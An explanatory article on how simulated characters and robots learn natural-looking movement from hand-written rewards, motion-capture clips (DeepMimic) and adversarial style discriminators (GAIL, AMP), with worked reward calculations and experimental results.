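# Learning unwritten standards of style from examples and from human judgments

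## Why is natural movement easy to recognise and hard to specify?

A tacit standard is one that people apply reliably when they judge or perform something but cannot state as a complete rule. For example, almost anyone can see that a walk looks stiff, or that an animated character's feet slide, without being able to write down everything that makes a walk look natural. Good prose is probably another example. Tacit standards became a practical problem in computing when researchers began to train simulated characters, robots and later language models automatically, which requires a standard that a computer can apply. The two main ways to supply such a standard without writing it down are to give the computer examples of the desired behaviour and to ask people to judge what it produces.

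The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi had already discussed this idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that a person can recognise a face among a million without being able to say how. A rule may still exist even if people cannot state it, and many movement researchers have hoped to find one.

Doing a thing well, judging whether someone else has done it well, and stating the rule are separate abilities. Most adults can walk naturally and spot a limp from across the street, but most can only judge a backflip, not do one. A gymnast can do both, but will still have trouble describing a backflip fully enough for someone who has never seen one.

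### Judging a walk from a dozen dots

People can recognise human movement from very little visual information. In the early 1970s Gunnar Johansson fixed small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that only the lights showed. According to *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light*, adults who watched the dozen or so moving dots reported a vivid experience of a person walking, dancing or cycling, and they needed only about 200 milliseconds to recognise a walk. They recognised nothing in a single still frame. Infants prefer an upright dot walker to an upside-down one from about three months, though apparently not at two months.

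Untrained viewers can also read the actor's gender and mood from the dots, according to *Interactions between motion and form processing in the human visual system*. About forty years after Johansson's films, researchers still disputed whether the brain does this by analysing the motion, the shape the dots imply, or both. Some of the sensitivity seems to need very little practice. *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a meta-analysis, cites work in which two-day-old newborns preferred biological to non-biological motion.

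These experimenters mostly tested whether people could find a person in the dots and what they could tell about that person. We can plausibly infer from the results that people would also notice when a simulated walk is slightly wrong, but that is a finer judgment.

### A figure that earns reward for moving forward

A computer has to get the standard from somewhere, and in reinforcement learning it comes in the form of a number. Take a simulated human figure. Many times a second a program called the policy receives a description of the figure's situation (joint angles, speeds, contact with the ground, the terrain ahead) and chooses an action, which here means the torque, or turning force, to apply at each joint. The simulator works out the physical result and returns the new situation together with a number, the reward. During training the policy makes a great many attempts, and the algorithm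 adjusts it to make the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible on average. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. After each batch of attempts the algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to a higher total than expected, and less probable if it led to a lower one. Nobody shows the figure how to walk, so whatever the designer wants has to be in the reward.

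The simplest reward for walking is forward speed, and Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, came close to using only that. Their humanoid had 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and motors for 21 of them. Its reward at each step was

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, w the sideways speed, y the distance from the middle of the track and u the list of torques. The final 0.02 is a small bonus for not having fallen. A figure that runs down the middle at 3 metres per second earns 3 for its speed, loses 0.045 through the second term, gains the 0.02, and then pays something for torque. The arms come into the formula directly at only one place, the torque term. Two runners with the same speed, the same path and the same torque bill get the same reward,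 even if one of them holds its arms above its head.

The training worked as measured by the reward. The humanoids jumped across gaps, got over obstacles and found their way through slalom walls. But Heess and colleagues themselves described the results as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which instead trained characters to copy recorded clips, listed the faults as extraneous upper-body motion (the flailing arms), peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture.

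In the 2017 experiments, Heess and colleagues repeated the training with the same settings and a different random start, and got very different behaviour, sometimes with no difference in performance. The reward therefore could not be used to tell the good-looking runners from the silly ones. The researchers did find some pleasing gaits for each terrain, but presumably somebody had to watch the videos to identify them.

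The researchers wanted robust skills and deliberately kept the reward simple. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) described the general difficulty in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, a post for their laboratory, DeepMind. They noted that the goal in Go is to win, but a backflip is hard to describe. They also conceded that movements learned from scratch often do not look human, and another of the papers they announced in the post used motion capture, which records a real person's movements.

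### The rules animators tried

Animators were writing rules for natural movement long before 2017. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on learning style from clips, lists symmetry, stability and low effort as typical rules. It argues that such rules can improve realism but may not suit every behaviour, and that a designer may have to rebalance them for each new task.

Low effort has the strongest scientific support as a criterion for natural movement, since people do seem to walk in a way that saves energy. *Learning Physics-Based Motion Style with Nonlinear Inverse Optimization* (Liu, Hertzmann and Popović, 2005) explains the limits of this criterion. Earlier animators had computed whole movements by searching for the one that took the least exertion and still obeyed the laws of physics. This gave reasonable jumps, dives and acrobatics, because a body in the middle of a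 high jump has few options. But a person can walk across a room in many physically possible ways, so the look of a walk depends on fine details, such as how springy the tendons are and which joints the walker prefers to use. Liu and colleagues built these details into their model, but found the values "too difficult to design by hand" and estimated them from a short recording of a real person.

The effort rule is also hard to apply in reinforcement learning. If the penalty is high, the figure tends to learn to stand still or fall over slowly; if it is low, it makes little visible difference. To avoid this, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, used a simulated spring that steadied the figure and pushed it forward during training, and that the algorithm gradually weakened. They also penalised asymmetry, which they measured as the squared difference between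 the policy's action in each situation and the mirror image of the action it would choose in the mirrored situation.

Both devices helped. A simulated pair of legs walked with an average torque of about 2.0, compared with 6.0 for a pair that had neither device and also had a weaker effort penalty. When the legs ran, the symmetry term cut an index of left-right imbalance from 0.50 to 0.003. Suitable gaits also appeared at different speeds, although the short rule didn't specify them.

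The weights still needed adjusting. Yu and colleagues halved the humanoid's effort weight between walking and running, from 0.3 to 0.15, but raised a four-legged figure's from 0.2 to 0.35 between the slow gait and the fast one. They call the reward functions nearly identical, and the changes are small, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted one from the other. Symmetry also needed a careful definition. A person with a 10-kilogram object in one hand should not look symmetrical, which is one advantage of comparing actions rather than poses. The walking humanoid kept its arms almost still, although most people swing theirs, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality remained below that of animation based on recorded movement.

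Researchers also hoped that making the simulated body more realistic would by itself make its movement more realistic. In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) used a simulator of human muscles to learn the limits on joint torque and how much energy movement uses, then applied both to very different tasks. In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) simulated up to 90 muscles directly.

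The best case for a written rule is a reward for keeping up a speed of 1.2 metres per second, using little muscle effort and avoiding pain. Without the pain term, the walking figure could save effort by over-extending its knee and resting on the limit of the joint, which no healthy person would do. The pain term therefore penalises torque against a joint's limit, and also impact whenever the force on a foot exceeds 1.2 times body weight. A strong effort penalty from the start made learning collapse, so the algorithm raised the penalty only while the figure was walking well.

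Four different bodies learned to walk with this one reward. Schumacher and colleagues measured the share of the stride during which the average movement stayed within one standard deviation of recorded human walking. It was 67 per cent for the body with 18 muscles, 73 per cent for the one with 22, 43 per cent for the one with 80 and 50 per cent for the one with 90. The measure is strict, since a slightly shifted joint angle fails it. How well such measures predict what viewers think is a separate question. The walkers were also robust. The simplest one had trained only on flat ground, but on rough ground it covered about 10 metres on average, compared with 2.5 for an older controller built from reflexes.

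*Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), the published version, describes this as locomotion without demonstrations. That is true of the training itself, but the 2023 paper explains that recorded human walking was used to set the reward weights, and the strides it compares with human data come from the most human-like policy in ten training runs. For sprinting, Schumacher and colleagues dropped the effort penalty. They also suspect that saving energy is not enough to produce a human gait when the learning algorithm is so flexible. A short written rule can therefore produce fairly natural walking, probably more natural than most people would have guessed in 2017, but this one relied on recorded human walking as the standard.

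Engineers who build walking robots still write rules of this kind. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) trains robots to mimic recorded movement, but its reward for humanoids still includes terms against shuffling, sliding feet and too wide a stance, and a term to keep the soles level, with separate tables of weights for two robot models. *FORGE* (2026), another humanoid project, adds a reward for moving the hands along a set path that depends on the commanded speed. Its simplified model of the body ignores the inertia of the limbs, so the policy otherwise had almost no physical reason to swing its arms. A designer can keep adding such terms for a long time, because each one rules out a bad walk without describing a good one.

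### Showing and judging

The alternative is to leave the rule unwritten and use the abilities people do have. Someone who can perform the behaviour can supply a demonstration, a recorded example of it. An actor walks in front of motion-capture cameras, and the figure then earns reward for moving as the actor did. This can save much of the tuning. In *T-GMP* (2026), a humanoid-robot project with a style reward learned from examples, the policy became much less sensitive to the hand-set weights, and one set of weights needed only minimal adjustment for later training runs. But this method requires someone who can perform the behaviour and has roughly the right body. No demonstration could be recorded for one of the creatures that Yu and colleagues taught to walk, because it was a six-legged creature of their own design.

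Someone who can't do a backflip, or describe one, can still compare attempts at it. The person watches two short clips of the figure's attempts and says which is better, and a network trained on many such answers then provides the reward. The figure does have to produce attempts that differ enough for the comparison to be useful.

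## How does a simulated character copy a recorded movement?

A motion-capture clip is a list of poses. Each frame holds the position of the actor's pelvis and the angle of every joint, and an animation program can play the frames back on a drawn figure. The drawn figure can't fall over or respond to anything, so it walks straight through a step placed in its path. A simulated character has weight and moves only when forces act on it. The clip contains no forces, because the cameras recorded the actor's movement but not the muscle forces that produced it.

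Forces calculated in advance from the actor's poses may topple the character, because its limbs have different weights from the actor's. They also don't account for how the character is leaning at the time. In their *DeepMimic* experiments, Peng and colleagues showed how much a controller depends on the body it was trained on. They trained one controller to make a 45-kilogram figure run and another to make it do a backflip, then used both on a simulated Atlas robot, which weighs almost 170 kilograms. On a scale from 0 to 1, Atlas scored 0.013 for the run and 0.014 for the backflip. Controllers trained on Atlas from the same clips scored 0.846 and 0.630.

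So the character needs a policy that chooses each action to suit its own body and its situation at that moment.

### Behavioural cloning

The most direct way to get such a policy is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. A network then learns to predict the action from the situation. This suits driving, where the computer can record how the expert turns the steering wheel, but not a motion-capture clip, which has no record of the actions.

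Even with recorded actions, cloned policies tend to drift. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the kinds of situation that the expert met. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them over T steps. But a mistake can take the policy into a situation that the expert never met, where it has learned nothing useful and will probably make another. A mistake at any step can therefore spoil all the steps after it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²ε as the worst case. For ten seconds of movement at 30 decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.3 mistakes and T²ε is 90.

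Ross and colleagues tested this with a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. An expert drove lap after lap, but the cloned policy kept falling off however many laps it learned from. The laps were nearly all alike, and a good driver's laps contain few examples of steering back from the edge. The researchers then let the policy drive, recorded how the expert would have steered in the situations it reached, added those answers to the data and trained it again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. An actor could hardly provide such corrections for a simulated body, since people don't know what torque they apply at the knee.

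Drift can be even worse for bodies than for games. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions vary continuously, as joint torques do, the error of a simple cloned policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. For discrete choices, such as chess moves or the words in a sentence, the error grows at most polynomially. They also found ways to avoid the exponential growth, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

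### Rewarding closeness to the clip

DeepMimic trains a policy by reinforcement learning, without recorded actions. The reward at each step depends on how closely the character's movement matches the clip, and the policy has to find by trial and error which actions produce that movement. Training also includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, so it gets the practice at recovering that the cloned kart driver lacked.

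The policy chooses an action 30 times a second. It receives the position, rotation and speed of each part of the body, and the phase φ, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. For a repeating movement such as walking, φ then goes back to 0. The walking clip lasts 1.26 seconds, so after 0.63 seconds φ is 0.5 and the character should be in the pose from the middle of the clip. Without φ, the policy could not easily distinguish the moment before a backflip from the moment after it, since the character is standing in both.

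The policy's action is a target angle for each joint. A simple controller then pulls the joint towards that angle like a damped spring. A spring under load stops short of its target, so the policy may have to set a target beyond the angle in the clip.

After each step the program compares the character with the pose that is due. This tracking reward has four terms, each of which takes the differences, squares them, adds them up and puts the sum into an exponential:

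| Term | What it compares with the clip | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Angle of each joint, in radians | exp(−2 × sum of squares) | 0.65 |
| Velocity | Turning speed of each joint, in radians per second | exp(−0.1 × sum of squares) | 0.10 |
| Hands and feet | Position of each hand and foot, in metres | exp(−40 × sum of squares) | 0.15 |
| Centre of mass | Position of the body's centre of mass, in metres | exp(−10 × squared distance) | 0.10 |

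Every term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The weights add up to 1, so the whole reward also lies between 0 and 1.

If every joint is right except one elbow, which is off by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the sum of squares is 0.25 and the pose term is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. After weighting, the term adds 0.39 to the reward instead of the full 0.65. If five joints are each off by 0.1 radians instead, the sum is only 0.05 and the term is about 0.90. One badly wrong joint therefore lowers the reward more than several slightly wrong ones. If the elbow is off by 2 radians, the term is about 0.0003, and reducing the error to 1.5 radians raises it only to about 0.01. A character that is far from the clip therefore gets almost no extra reward for moving a little closer. This makes learning harder early in training, when most poses are far off.

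The scales also determine how much each error matters. A hand 20 centimetres out of place cuts the hands-and-feet term to about 0.20, but the same error in the centre of mass cuts its term only to 0.67. The runner from the previous section that holds its arms above its head would now lose a lot of reward.

### Where an attempt starts and stops

The reward alone was not enough for the harder movements. If every attempt at a backflip begins with the character standing, as the clip does, the character earns the reward for turning over in the air only after a well-coordinated jump. Until it can land, jumping earns it less than staying on the ground. Peng and colleagues therefore began each attempt at a random point in the clip, with the character already in the recorded pose. Some attempts started in mid-air, so the policy could learn the landing before the take-off.

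They also ended an attempt as soon as the head, the torso or certain other parts touched the ground, and gave no reward for the remaining time. Otherwise, much of the character's early training experience would have come from struggling on the floor.

To see what each device contributed, they trained policies without one or the other. These are the average scores, again from 0 to 1:

| Movement | Always starting at the beginning | No early ending | Both devices |
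|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| Spinkick | 0.858 | 0.358 | 0.848 |
| Sideflip | 0.717 | 0.355 | 0.823 |
| Backflip | 0.730 | 0.379 | 0.791 |

Walking needed neither device, but without the early ending, the scores for the other three movements fell by more than half. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), the researchers' account for a wider audience, describes the resulting backflip, in which the character falls over and then mimes the movement on the ground.

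The score for the backflip that always started at the beginning is more worrying. It was 0.730, only slightly below the full method's, but the character never turned over. It made a small hop backwards and stayed upright. Presumably it could match much of the clip, such as the crouch before the jump and the standing at the end, without doing the flip. Anyone watching would have seen at once that this was not a backflip, but the failure barely lowered the tracking reward. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour when they repeated some of the runs.

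### What the characters learned

With both devices, the humanoid learned 24 movements from clips of roughly half a second to five seconds each, including walking, crawling, cartwheels, vaults, two dances and a headspin. The scores ranged from 0.985 for the walk to 0.485 for the frontflip. A typical movement took about 60 million steps of practice, or about 23 days of simulated time, which took about two days to run on an eight-core computer. Peng and colleagues called the results nearly indistinguishable from the recordings as long as nothing disturbed the character, but this was their own judgment, not the result of a test with viewers.

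The characters could also cope with situations that were not in the clip. The runner stayed upright when pushed forward with 720 newtons for a fifth of a second, although nobody had pushed it during training. A policy that learned from a clip of a landing on flat ground could jump down from a two-metre ledge. The clip doesn't have to come from a person, either. The researchers had no recordings of a Tyrannosaurus or a dragon, so they used walks that an artist had animated by hand.

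An animator usually wants a character to do something useful as well as move like the clip. DeepMimic adds a task reward to the tracking reward, which here serves as the style reward:

r = 0.7 × (tracking reward) + 0.3 × (task reward)

In one task the character had to throw a ball at a target in the style of a recorded baseball pitch. The task reward rose as the ball got closer to the target. With both the task reward and the tracking reward, the character hit the target in 75 per cent of trials. With the tracking reward alone it hit in 5 per cent, because a faithful copy of the pitch sends the ball to much the same place wherever the target is. With the task reward alone it hit in 93 per cent, but it did so by running to the target with the ball in its hand. Adding the tracking reward therefore made the movement more natural but less accurate. In another task, kicking a target, the character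 did best with both rewards, succeeding in 99 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent for the tracking reward alone and 55 per cent for the task reward alone.

### The error measure is still a written rule

The clip saves the designer from describing a backflip, but the designer still has to write the rule for closeness to the clip by hand, including its four terms, their scales and their weights. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this and said the weights needed some care. In 2018 they used the same weights for every movement, which is much better than writing a new reward for each.

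Later work has shown that the same reward settings do not suit every character and movement. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, had to retune the DeepMimic reward carefully when they moved from a humanoid to a robot with a different body. In a parkour clip, the character tripped over the boxes and then ran on the spot. In about half of the training runs for the backflip and the cartwheel, the policy settled on a poor version of the movement. Their comparison put DeepMimic at something of a disadvantage, because it left out a rule that ends an attempt when the pose strays too far from the clip. Peng (2025), in *MimicKit*, a software package for training such characters, reports that this rule usually makes tracking much more accurate and consistent. The package includes the rule by default, but it gives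 the designer one more thing to set.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the hand-set weights with a network that learns during training how to weigh the different errors. With this network, the character cleared the parkour boxes and did the backflip more consistently. But it stood on the ground instead of doing the sideflip, and when running it was out of position by an average of 16.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 for the hand-written reward. People still chose which errors to give the network.

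In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compare pairs of simulated robots following the same recorded movement. The researchers preferred the robot with the smaller average error in its joint angles in about 80 per cent of cases. Errors in joint speed or body position predicted their preference in 84 per cent of cases, and a score learned from their judgments did so in 91 per cent. Pose error is thus a fairly good guide to what people prefer, but an average over joints and frames can hide a sliding foot or a mistimed step, which people notice.

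### Following one clip at a time

Another difficulty is that the phase advances with the clock, so a character that stumbles cannot take an extra half-second to recover and then resume where it left off. Peng still recommends DeepMimic as a starting point, especially when an animator wants an exact copy, but describes its policies as inflexible.

Tracking is nevertheless no longer limited to single clips. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes training on 12,175 clips with much the same method: a reward made of tracking terms, random starting points and ending an attempt early when the body strays too far from the recorded movement. The clips need preparation, because a movement that was possible for the actor may be impossible for the robot. In *OmniTrack*'s (2026) experiments, policies trained on uncorrected clips got worse as the collection grew. *Robust and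 Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes removing impossible, poor and repetitive clips, which left only about 3.5 hours of movement.

A policy of this kind can follow thousands of clips, but something else has to supply the clip. At every step, the reward compares the character with one pose from one recording. DeepMimic relaxed this a little by comparing the character with several clips and counting only the best match. This worked well with five clips of walking and turning, and the character switched between them as its direction changed. When Peng and colleagues mixed very different movements, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy sometimes learned only some of them. They had more success training a separate policy for each of eight movements and switching between the policies, but they did not try a large library.

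Hours of unsorted recordings have no labels showing where a walk ends and a turn begins, or which part would help with a given task. To use them for tracking, someone has to cut and label them or build a planner that picks the next clip. In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues try to use such recordings without doing either.

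## How does a collection of clips become a reward for style?

A tracking reward requires knowing which recorded pose the character should be in at each moment. Unsorted recordings don't provide that, so the reward instead depends on whether a short piece of movement resembles anything in the collection. Nobody can write a rule for that resemblance either, so a network called a discriminator has to learn it. The discriminator trains on a mixture of recorded movement and the policy's own movement and learns to tell them apart. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded. Both keep training, so as the policy's movement gets closer to the recordings, the discriminator has to learn to detect smaller differences.

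Researchers had already used this kind of contest between two networks to generate realistic images. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to behaviour.

### Matching how often things happen

Ho and Ermon started from an older method, inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximise, then trains a policy on that reward. Many versions are slow because they retrain a policy for each candidate reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if the search can consider any reward, the final policy reaches each situation and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does. Since the reward is only used to produce this match, they looked for a way to train for the match directly.

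An exact match would be no use in practice, because a few recordings contain a tiny fraction of the situations an expert could meet, and the policy would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon instead trained the policy to reduce a measure of the distance between its frequencies and the expert's, which a discriminator can estimate from samples. In the notation that later papers use, the discriminator's output D is near 1 for the expert's behaviour and near 0 for the policy's, and the policy's reward is −log(1 − D). The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.1, 0.7 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. Training alternates between the two networks. The policy acts, the discriminator trains on the results, and the policy trains on the discriminator's new scores.

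This worked very well on simulated control tasks. On the hardest task, making a humanoid move forward, the policy performed as well as the expert however few recordings it had, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. However, the method needed about as many simulated steps as it had taken to train the expert.

But the expert was a policy that had learned each task from a known reward. It had the same body as the imitator, and the computer had a complete record of its actions. Ho and Ermon also measured success by the original task reward, so we can't tell from their results whether anything looked natural.

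### Weak results with motion capture

Motion capture is much harder to learn from. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) used a public library of recordings. The recordings didn't include the actions, the actors' bodies differed from the simulated one, and some feet floated above the floor or sank into it.

The missing actions didn't matter much in a test with a simple two-legged walker. The policy learned equally well whether or not the discriminator received the actions, which makes sense because an action can usually be roughly inferred from the states before and after it.

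The results depended heavily on the discriminator's inputs. With less than 30 seconds of recorded walking and every joint angle as input, training on the full humanoid failed, and the arms in particular moved jerkily. Merel and colleagues then gave the discriminator only a few indirect measurements, such as the body's speed and turning rate and the positions of the head, hands and feet relative to the pelvis. The walking improved dramatically. They suspected that small errors in the joint angles had been adding up between the torso and the hands.

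The same method produced a drunken walk and a chicken-like walk from about ten seconds of recording each, but it didn't work for every clip. Some policies learned to get up from the floor, then fell over and got up again indefinitely. With a label for each behaviour, one policy learned to run straight, veer left and veer right, and a person could steer it with a keyboard across half a football pitch to score a goal. For stairs, the researchers trained the running policy further with a reward for forward speed, so at that stage the reward did nothing to preserve the style.

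Merel and colleagues had no measure of how good the imitation was and had to rely on their own eyes. A year later, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, rebuilt the method and measured it against single clips. These are the average errors in joint rotation, in radians:

| Method | Run | Backflip | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2017 method | 0.52 | 1.33 | 2.61 |
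| Same idea with a better network | 0.17 | 0.74 | 1.31 |
| With a limit on the discriminator's information | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| DeepMimic's tracking reward | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

An error of 1.33 radians is about 76 degrees, so the rebuilt method was not producing a recognisable backflip. The limit in the third row deals with a discriminator that has become too accurate. If it can identify all of the policy's movements with certainty, a slightly better attempt scores no higher than a very poor one, and the scores don't show how to improve the policy. The researchers therefore restricted how much information about each movement could pass through the discriminator, which kept it from being certain.

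That nearly matched tracking, at least for running. But each policy still learned from one clip and needed the phase to stay synchronized with it, so it could not yet use a library of clips.

### Separating the task from the style

In *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, Peng and colleagues removed the phase and trained on whole collections. Their reward at each step is

r = 0.5 × (task reward) + 0.5 × (style reward)

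The task reward says what the character should achieve, and a person writes it by hand. This is usually easy. In the heading task, for example, the character must move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second, and the task reward is

exp(−0.25 × (target speed − actual speed in that direction)²)

If the target is 4.5 metres per second, a character that walks at 1.5 gets a reward of about 0.11, and one that runs at 4 gets about 0.94. The formula has no term for arms, posture or gait.

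The style reward comes from the discriminator, which acts as a motion prior, a model that scores how closely a movement resembles a collection of reference motions. The discriminator doesn't receive the target speed or any other information about the task, so the designer can swap the recordings and keep the task the same. With different recordings, the same heading task produced an ordinary walker, a stealthy one and a shambling zombie.

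An AMP character can take an extra step without losing reward, as long as the step looks like a recorded one. A DeepMimic character has to match the pose set for each moment.

### From two successive poses to a number

The discriminator receives a transition, which is a pair of successive states one thirtieth of a second apart. Each state consists of the speed and turning rate of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. These are all relative to the character's body, so walking north looks the same as walking east. Someone still has to choose these measurements, as Merel and colleagues found, but doesn't have to decide how much each should count.

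For its training, AMP borrows a formula from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, who had used it for images. The discriminator should output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's, and its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

average of (D − 1)² over recorded transitions + average of (D + 1)² over the policy's transitions

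The more common formula converts the discriminator's output into a probability. Once the discriminator can easily separate the two groups, as it generally can early on, those probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and barely respond to small improvements. Squared errors don't flatten out this way.

The program then turns the score into a style reward between 0 and 1:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

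A transition that scores 1 gets the full reward, one that scores 0 gets 0.75, and one that scores −1 or below gets nothing.

A gradient penalty helps keep the training steady. It is an extra term in the discriminator's loss that grows with the steepness of the score around recorded movements. Suppose bending the knee slightly more than the actor did would raise the score. The policy would then learn to bend it further, the discriminator would correct for this, and the two could go back and forth for a long time. The penalty discourages this by flattening the score around the recordings. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, removing this penalty did the most harm.

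The other device is a replay buffer, which stores 100,000 transitions from recent rounds of training. The discriminator trains on samples from this buffer, not just on the policy's latest attempts, so it can't specialise in them.

A round of training then goes like this:

1. The policy controls the character, with DeepMimic's random starting poses and, for most tasks, its early endings.
2. For every step, the program calculates the task reward, gets the discriminator's score for the transition, converts it into the style reward and adds the two.
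3. After 4,096 steps, a little over two minutes of simulated time, it adds the new transitions to the store.
4. It draws 256 transitions from the recordings and 256 from the store and adjusts the discriminator, and repeats this several times.
5. It adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning on the combined reward.

Training a policy took 100 to 300 million steps, roughly two to five times as many as DeepMimic typically needed for one clip. The training ran for 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

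### What earns the style reward

A short calculation shows that the discriminator's score measures something other than how natural a movement is, although Peng and colleagues describe the motion prior as an estimate of naturalness or style.

Take one particular transition. Let d_M be how often it occurs in the recordings and d_π how often it occurs in the policy's movement. Leaving aside the gradient penalty, its share of the discriminator's loss is

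d_M (D − 1)² + d_π (D + 1)²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, that is, where d_M (D − 1) + d_π (D + 1) = 0. The best possible score is therefore

D = (d_M − d_π) / (d_M + d_π)

which is a special case of a formula that Mao and colleagues derived for any pair of target values. Now write q for d_π / (d_M + d_π). If someone mixed equal numbers of recorded and simulated transitions and drew this one, q would be the probability that it came from the policy. Since D − 1 equals −2q, the style reward becomes

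1 − 0.25 × (2q)² = 1 − q²

A transition that is three times as common in the recordings as in the policy's movement has a q of 0.25 and earns a reward of 0.94. If it is equally common in both, q is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. If it is three times as common in the policy's movement, q is 0.75 and the reward is 0.44. A transition that never occurs in the recordings has a q of 1 and earns no reward, even if it looks graceful.

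So the style reward depends on relative frequency. To see what this means, imagine a collection in which 90 per cent of the steps are ordinary walking and 10 per cent are limping, because one of the actors had a sore foot. Treat each kind of step as if it were a single transition. The rewards then depend on how much the policy limps:

| Share of steps on which the policy limps | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a limping step | Average |
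|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

A policy that always walks well can earn more by starting to limp, and if it limps too much, it can earn more by limping less. It settles at 10 per cent limping, the same share as in the recordings, where every step earns 0.75. This is also the highest average any policy can reach against an ideal discriminator. The calculation does not depend on whether limping is good or bad. If the collection contains only movement that people like, its frequencies are a fair substitute for quality, but whoever chose the clips made that judgment about quality.

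Once the policy matches the recordings, the reward is the same for everything it does and no longer guides training. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2017)* makes this point about Ho and Ermon's version, whose discriminator ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere and so can't serve as a reward on its own. A real discriminator never quite reaches that point, because its data is limited, the gradient penalty constrains it, and the replay buffer includes data from older versions of the policy. But the calculation explains why a finished discriminator, whose scores reflect the difference between the recordings and one particular policy, is of little use for training the next character.

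Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, tried to avoid this problem with a reward that doesn't depend on the policy. They first train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples, on the recordings alone. During the character's training, the program adds noise to a piece of the character's movement and has the frozen network predict that noise. The prediction tends to be more accurate when the movement resembles the recordings, so a smaller error earns a higher style reward. Mu and colleagues report results comparable in quality to those of the best adversarial methods. They could also reuse one model for many tasks, turn it into 100 separate style rewards, and discard the recordings once they had trained it.

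### Walking, running and things no clip shows

The derivation explains the effect of the style reward alone. In most of the *AMP* experiments, the task reward also shapes the policy, and the interesting results come from combining the two.

In the heading task, Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid with a collection of walking, jogging and running clips. Nobody labelled the clips or specified which gait belonged to which speed. The humanoid walked when the target speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. It also leaned into turns and slowed before sharp ones.

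The likely reason is that the discriminator doesn't receive the target speed, so it can only respond to the overall mixture of movements. The policy can match much of that mixture by walking when the target speed is low and running when it is high. Doing so also earns the most task reward.

To check that the variety came from the recordings, the researchers trained other policies on walking clips only or running clips only. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average task return was 0.90 with the mixed collection, 0.63 with running only and 0.46 with walking only. Policies trained only on walking never ran, and those trained only on running couldn't slow down enough.

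These scores need context because a character can earn much of the task reward without matching the target speed. If the target speeds are evenly spread, a character that always goes in the right direction at a steady 3 metres per second averages about 0.75, and one that always walks at 1 metre per second averages about 0.44. The policy that had only seen walking therefore did hardly better than one that ignored the target speed. The policy that scored 0.90 was changing its pace, since that score is well above what any single speed can earn. The stealthy walker scored 0.89 and the zombie 0.94, but both had an easier task, with a fixed target of 1 metre per second.

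In another task the character had to reach a target and hit it. Some clips showed people walking and others showed people punching, but none contained both. The policy learned to walk up to the target and then punch it, with an average return of 0.73. The discriminator receives only two successive states, so it can't detect that no actor ever performed these actions in that order. It scores only whether each thirtieth of a second resembles the recordings, and the end of a walk and the start of a punch presumably pass through similar standing poses.

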